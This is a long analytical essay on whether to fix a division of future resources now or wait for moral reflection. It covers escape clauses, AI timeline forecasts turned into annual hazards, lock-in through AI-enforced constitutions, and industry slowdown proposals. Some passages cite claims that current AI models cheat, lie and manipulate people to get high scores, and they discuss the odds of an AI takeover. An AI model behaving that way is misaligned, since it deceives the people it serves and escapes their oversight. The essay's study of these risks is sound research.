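If the chance of proper use, g, is 30% and the chance of abuse, x, is 20%, it is worth 0.761, so she should include the clause. She should do so whenever g is more than about four-fifths of x.

Rivals who will keep their own values have less to gain from the clause. Learning which theory is true does not make an even division more valuable to either of them, but a 20% chance of abuse lowers its value from 0.707 to 0.666. The clause is worth having for them only if it corrects mistakes about their own interests, for example if one side accepted terms that it would have rejected had it understood them.

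The wording can reduce the chance of abuse. The agreement could limit an arbiter to considering what the parties could have known when they signed, so that a change in their relative strength would not be grounds for release. It could instead require both sides to consent to any change. They could then still adopt terms that both preferred, and neither could leave simply because it had won. But mutual consent protects poorly against a one-sided mistake, because the party that benefits can refuse to correct it. It also fails if the stronger side can force the weaker one to agree.

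### Agreeing on principles

In his comment on finm's summary of the Forethought paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked whether parties who can trust someone wiser to cancel a bad deal under an escape clause could also trust that judge to write a good one. The parties would agree now only on general principles of exchange, and wiser people or AI systems would later interpret them fairly. He suspected that really wise deals would look quite different from any that Forethought had described, which is a reason not to fix the details early.

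Such an agreement could preserve nearly all the value of reflection, but it replaces the risk that the window will close with the risk that one side will capture the interpreters. In the running example, suppose that fair interpreters would give everything to the true theory. Otherwise, one side captures them and takes everything, and each side is equally likely to succeed. The agreement is then better than a fixed 69/31 division if the chance of fair interpretation is above 44%, which is also the lowest survival probability that justifies waiting.

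They can protect themselves in the same way by guaranteeing each theory 10% and leaving the rest to the interpreters. This is better than either a fixed division or trusting the interpreters completely when the chance of fair interpretation is between 28% and 72%.

Vague principles also leave the difficult bargaining for later, when one side may be strong enough to impose its own reading. Christiano suggested a principle that might prevent this. Two parties in a hurry could agree to divide the resources long after the competition, in the way they would have chosen if they had never learned who won. A detailed prediction of that imagined bargain would set the shares. Alternatively, they could isolate themselves from news of the contest until they had finished negotiating. Both ideas would let the parties learn about values without losing the uncertainty that makes insurance possible. Christiano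 called them weird, and both require the winner to honour the result.

### Small early steps

Each of these designs needs institutions that nobody has tested on such a scale, and waiting will not test them. Tewari (2026) studies a similar problem in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, where a firm can deploy a full AI system now, run a small pilot or wait. A firm that waits or runs a pilot sees how good AI has become before deciding whether to deploy, but only the firm that runs a pilot also learns how to use the technology well.

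In the model, the yearly benefit of a deployed system is the firm's capability multiplied by the quality of the AI. In Tewari's illustrative figures, deployment costs 2, and a pilot costing 0.12 raises the firm's capability from 0.8 to 1.2. A firm that deploys at once captures only part of later improvements, here 20%. The next table applies these figures to two invented forecasts of next year's AI quality, both averaging 1.8.

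| | Quality certain to be 1.8 | Quality equally likely to be 1.0 or 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −0.098 | −0.098 |
| Run a pilot | 0.032 | 0.412 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.038 |

The uncertainty does not change the value of deploying now, because good and bad news cancel out for a firm that has already committed. A firm that has run a pilot can deploy if the quality is 2.6 and decline if it is 1.0, so it gains from good news and avoids the loss from bad news. Waiting has the same advantage, but an unprepared firm earns much less from good news. Tewari proves that greater uncertainty with the same average never lowers the value of piloting or waiting, and never changes the value of immediate deployment.

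A pilot is better than waiting only if it adds more to the value of the later decision than it costs, so uncertainty alone does not justify one. A polished demonstration that teaches the firm nothing transferable fails this test. Immediate commitment can be better than a pilot. When Tewari uses a different spread of possible qualities with the same average of 1.8, the pilot is worth 0.117, but deploying at once would be worth 0.358 to a firm that could capture 80% of later improvements. A division that fixes shares but lets their owners keep learning has similar flexibility.

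The comparison with dividing resources has limits. Tewari treats competition between firms only as a fixed cost of delay and assumes that the firm knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. The figures are not estimated from data, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI.

A pilot for dividing future resources could be a small treaty on monitoring, a limited sharing of resources near Earth or a private deal that an AI system arbitrates. Its main benefit would be practice in making agreements that hold. Suppose that reflection in the running example is perfect and the window has a 50% chance of staying open. If people would honour a division with probability 0.6, whether it is made now or later, waiting is worth 0.65 and committing at once is worth 0.633. If a pilot raised the probability for a later division to 0.9, waiting would be worth 0.725. The decider should be willing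 to give up nearly 20% of all future resources for that improvement.

Rivals have to be more careful about what a pilot reveals. Inspections that test whether each side can monitor the other may also show which is ahead, which would remove the leader's reason to insure itself. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing on a guaranteed minimum before the inspections begin.

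## How long the window may last and how fast reflection could work

Nobody has measured the hazard that the window will close. Most of the literature focuses on the arrival of highly capable AI, for which the nearest evidence is forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. These forecasts are only proxies, because the window could close before a milestone, after it or not at all.

### Turning forecasts into hazards

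If the hazard is constant, a forecast that an event has probability p of happening within n years implies an annual hazard of −ln(1 − p)/n. For even odds, this is (ln 2)/n, or about 0.69/n. The conversions below count from the end of 2026 and, where a forecast names only a year, to the end of that year.

In March 2026, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, the median answer to Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was September 2032. By July it was October 2032. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their demanding definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of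 human labour.

Forecasts can depend more on the wording of the question than on the choice of forecaster. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a December 2024 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

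In November 2026, several forecasters gave much earlier dates after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

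*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, predicted that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50%, and Ege Erdil around 20%, that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029.

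| Who made the forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Rough annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Above 69% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | One in three within a year | 41% |
| Kokotajlo | AI beats every human expert | Above 50% before 2029 | Above 35% |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | 12% |
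| Erdil | AI beats every human expert | About 20% before 2029 | 11% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | 5% |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines do every task better | Median 2042 | 4% |
| Expert panel | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 | 3% |
| AI Impacts respondents | Every occupation automated | Median 2098 | 1% |

A hazard of 69% a year means even odds within the year.

In the running example, which uses invented values, the break-even hazard for ten years of reflection is 8.2% if the verdict is always right, 4.0% if it is right 80% of the time, and 0.5% if it is right 60% of the time. If the arrival of general AI closed the window, committing would be better under the Metaculus forecast at all three levels of accuracy. Under the expert panel's forecast, waiting would be better unless the verdict were right only 60% of the time.

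A constant hazard fits the expert panel's forecasts poorly. The panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which implies a hazard of about 2.2% a year until 2039, 3.7% from 2039 to 2050 and 4.6% from 2050 to 2065. Only the lowest of these rates applies to a ten-year reflection that starts now. The panel also gave only an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and accounting for this lowers the early hazard to about 1.7% a year.

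### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Recent results are evidence against forecasts of slow AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

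In their survey, the expert panel's members predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person three to four hours, with an 80% success rate. METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. The AI Impacts forecasts have also moved steadily earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey, which suggests that the researchers were slow to respond to the evidence.

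The fast forecasts have a different weakness in that they depend heavily on evidence outsiders cannot check. Lifland and colleagues call METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the biggest single reason for their change of mind. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had assigned a probability of under 4% to the speed-up they now infer from the report. But the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret it.

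Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### What the milestones leave out

The hazard depends on both when AGI arrives and whether its arrival closes the window. thezvi separates the date on which AI reaches a given capability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. The window could stay open after AGI if, for example, two powers built it at about the same time and still needed each other's agreement. If AGI's arrival had a one-in-three chance of closing the window, the Metaculus forecast would imply a hazard of about 4% a year instead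 of 12%, and a decider with perfect reflection should wait.

Some of the danger also affects committing and waiting equally, so it should not influence the choice between them. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. AI systems that had seized control would probably ignore any division people had agreed, so a takeover, like extinction, would make both options worthless. If takeover accounted for half of Christiano's 41% annual hazard, the decider should count only the other half, about 20% a year. That rate still favours committing if reflection takes ten years.

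### When forecasters disagree

The expert panel implies a hazard of roughly 2% a year over the next decade, and Christiano's forecast implies roughly 40%. If the decider thinks each is equally likely to be right, the window has a 42% chance of lasting ten years, which is the average of 82% under the panel's hazard and 2% under Christiano's. Using the average hazard of 21% instead would understate that chance as 12%.

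The gap is wider than in the earlier example with rates of 2% and 18% because, at 40% a year, the window will almost certainly close within ten years, so an even higher rate would barely reduce its chance of survival. Doubling the fast estimate to 80% would raise the average hazard from 21% to 41% but lower the chance of survival only from 42% to 41%.

With perfect reflection, the decider should commit, though only just, since waiting is worth 0.709 and committing 0.721.

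The table shows how confident she must be in the fast view before she should commit, for two lengths of reflection.

| Verdict is right | Ten years of reflection | Two years of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 47% | Wait even if certain of the fast view |
| 80% | 18% | 56% |
| 60% | Commit even if certain of the slow view | 3% |

A decision-maker who expects to wait ten years for an 80% verdict should therefore commit now, even if she thinks the slow forecasters are probably right. If she expects to wait two years, she should commit now only if she thinks they are probably wrong.

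### How fast reflection could work

Shortening reflection from ten years to two raises every break-even hazard fivefold, to about 41%, 20% and 2.7% in the running example.

AI might make fast reflection possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, mentions AI-assisted moral reflection and AI that could devise new ethical arguments better than any human. Christiano thinks that in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans and think far faster, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

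The same systems could also speed up the events that close the window. If AI made reflection five times as fast and the hazard five times as high, the chance of finishing in time would not change.

The forecasts may be irrelevant if moral reflection makes little progress until capable AI arrives and nothing can close the window before then. In that case, a single decider loses nothing by waiting for AI, whether it arrives in 2027 or 2050, because she can still commit on that day. Her decision then depends on how long the window lasts afterwards. If it lasts two years on average, with a constant hazard of closing, she should keep waiting only if reflection will take less than about 20 months for a perfect verdict, nine months for an 80% verdict or six weeks for a 60% verdict. Rivals have less freedom to wait, because by the time AI arrives they may know which of them is ahead.

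People may be slower to decide than AI systems. In the 2021 exchange about separating deliberation from competition, Christiano imagined people deliberating for ten years or perhaps a generation, but conceded that this might not be realistic. His best guess, held with little confidence, was that AI systems would quickly reach agreements that kept slow deliberators from losing out to faster competitors, and that many people would then take years or decades to decide what to do with their resources.

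Faster reflection may also be less reliable. Christiano argues that current training methods produce AI models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. A model trained on people's approval might supply moral arguments that are persuasive rather than sound, and people may be unable to tell the difference.

Some loss of accuracy is worth accepting for a faster verdict. A verdict that is right 90% of the time after ten years has a break-even hazard of 6.1%. If AI delivered a verdict in two years that was right 70% of the time, the break-even hazard would rise to 9.9%, so the decider could tolerate more risk. If the two-year verdict were right only 60% of the time, the break-even hazard would be 2.7%, and the slow method would be better.

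### Whether an early decision would last

Past agreements have rarely lasted for centuries, but William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that future ones may. Rulers lost control because they died, could not choose their successors' values and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. Advanced AI could remove all three limits.

His main example is a constitution that AI enforces:

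1. Its founders train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. They give the AGI authority over police and military systems, which they also build to obey the constitution.
3. They store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. They reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions have kept the same goals.

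Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do. MacAskill thinks future methods for inspecting neural networks could make such verification possible in principle.

Settling space could also make early decisions permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. A rule that gives each star to whoever reaches it first would favour the most powerful groups of the time, and an auction would favour the richest. The first allocation might come soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

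Power that is secure for only a short time can become permanent. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years and uses them to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Because each period is twice as long as the last, 27 of them add up to more than a billion years. A government with a 99% chance of success in each period would have a 76% chance of lasting that long. With a 90% chance in each, it would have only a 6% chance, so the argument depends on entrenchment becoming extremely reliable.

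MacAskill thinks leaders can probably start such a process today, so the window could close unnoticed, years before any AI milestone. He also warns that even minimal moral norms, adopted worldwide, might lead step by step to a more thorough lock-in. The same danger applies to fixing a small guaranteed share now and trying to keep the rest open.

Sceptics reply that the effects of present choices will fade over time. If they all faded, dividing now, agreeing late and missing the window would lead to the same future, so that possibility favours neither committing nor waiting. The choice matters in the long run if some outcomes last longer than others. A single dominant power may be able to entrench itself more easily than two rivals could maintain a treaty, in which case an early division gives less protection than the running example assumes.

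MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. If this meant a one-in-three chance that everything would be settled by 2100, the hazard would average about 0.5% a year, much lower than most of the AI forecasts imply. His estimate is a personal judgement about the value of the future in general, so it is only a loose guide to the chance of agreeing on a division.

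### What delay itself costs

Deferring a division has no direct downside if nothing else has to wait for it. It has one if people postpone settling space, or building the AI that would make settlement possible, to keep the window open.

Delay seems to lose only a tiny share of the far future's value. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano guessed that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of the total value. In the running example, the loss would have to be about 0.17% a year, more than a million times his guess, to cancel the benefit of even a 60% verdict over ten years.

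If each year of delay loses a billionth of the future's value, a gain of one percentage point of that value is worth ten million years of delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned similarly in "Astronomical Waste", arguing that delaying space settlement loses an enormous number of potential lives, but that the risk of never settling matters far more. As *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts, he concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for risk-neutral utilitarians who want to maximize total wellbeing.

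*Beyond Existential Risk* disputes that conclusion because the quality of a surviving civilisation can vary widely. In its example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero but make the future permanently 5% less valuable. Expected value would fall from 99% to 95% of its potential. At Christiano's rate, a hasty division that permanently lost 5% of the future's value would do as much damage as 50 million years of delay.

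His figure leaves out people alive today, some of whom will die before advanced AI produces treatments that could have saved them. Someone who cares mainly about present people will therefore count each year of delay as a much greater loss.

A pause could also become permanent. At Christiano's rate, the expected loss from a 1% chance that people would never restart AI development would be a million times the loss from a ten-year delay. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Her post lists quickly written impressions, and she says she may be missing something.

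### Attempts to buy time

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. METR found that Anthropic's own progress sped up during this period, but its data end in late October, too early to show whether the call had any effect.

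The value of a slowdown depends on how long reflection takes. Suppose developers could guarantee that the window would stay open for some extra years, after which the usual hazard would apply. If perfect reflection took ten years, the guarantee would have to last 3.2 years to justify waiting at a 12% hazard, and about 8 years at a 40% hazard. But if AI shortened reflection to two years, a two-year guarantee would cover all of it. A pause would therefore work better if it left existing AI systems available for research, since they could speed up reflection.

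Christiano argues for slowing down now so that developers can stop later, when it matters most. He told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, leaving the companies unable to slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong. Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

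If only one side slowed down, its rival could gain leverage, so a joint agreement would protect both the window and the terms on offer. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests two such agreements, an international cap on computing power and a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space. The ban would keep open the choice of how to divide those resources even if AI development continued, as long as no country became strong enough to ignore it.

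In a reply to finm's forum post about early deals, Michael Dickens wrote that if the United States and China were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, he would much prefer them to agree not to build it until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely. He thought a global agreement on what a superintelligence should do would be worth having after that. This order suits a decider who wants time to reflect, because the first agreement would lower the hazard without fixing anyone's share of future resources. But that agreement would require much of the same trust and monitoring as a division, so powers that could not manage one might not manage the other.
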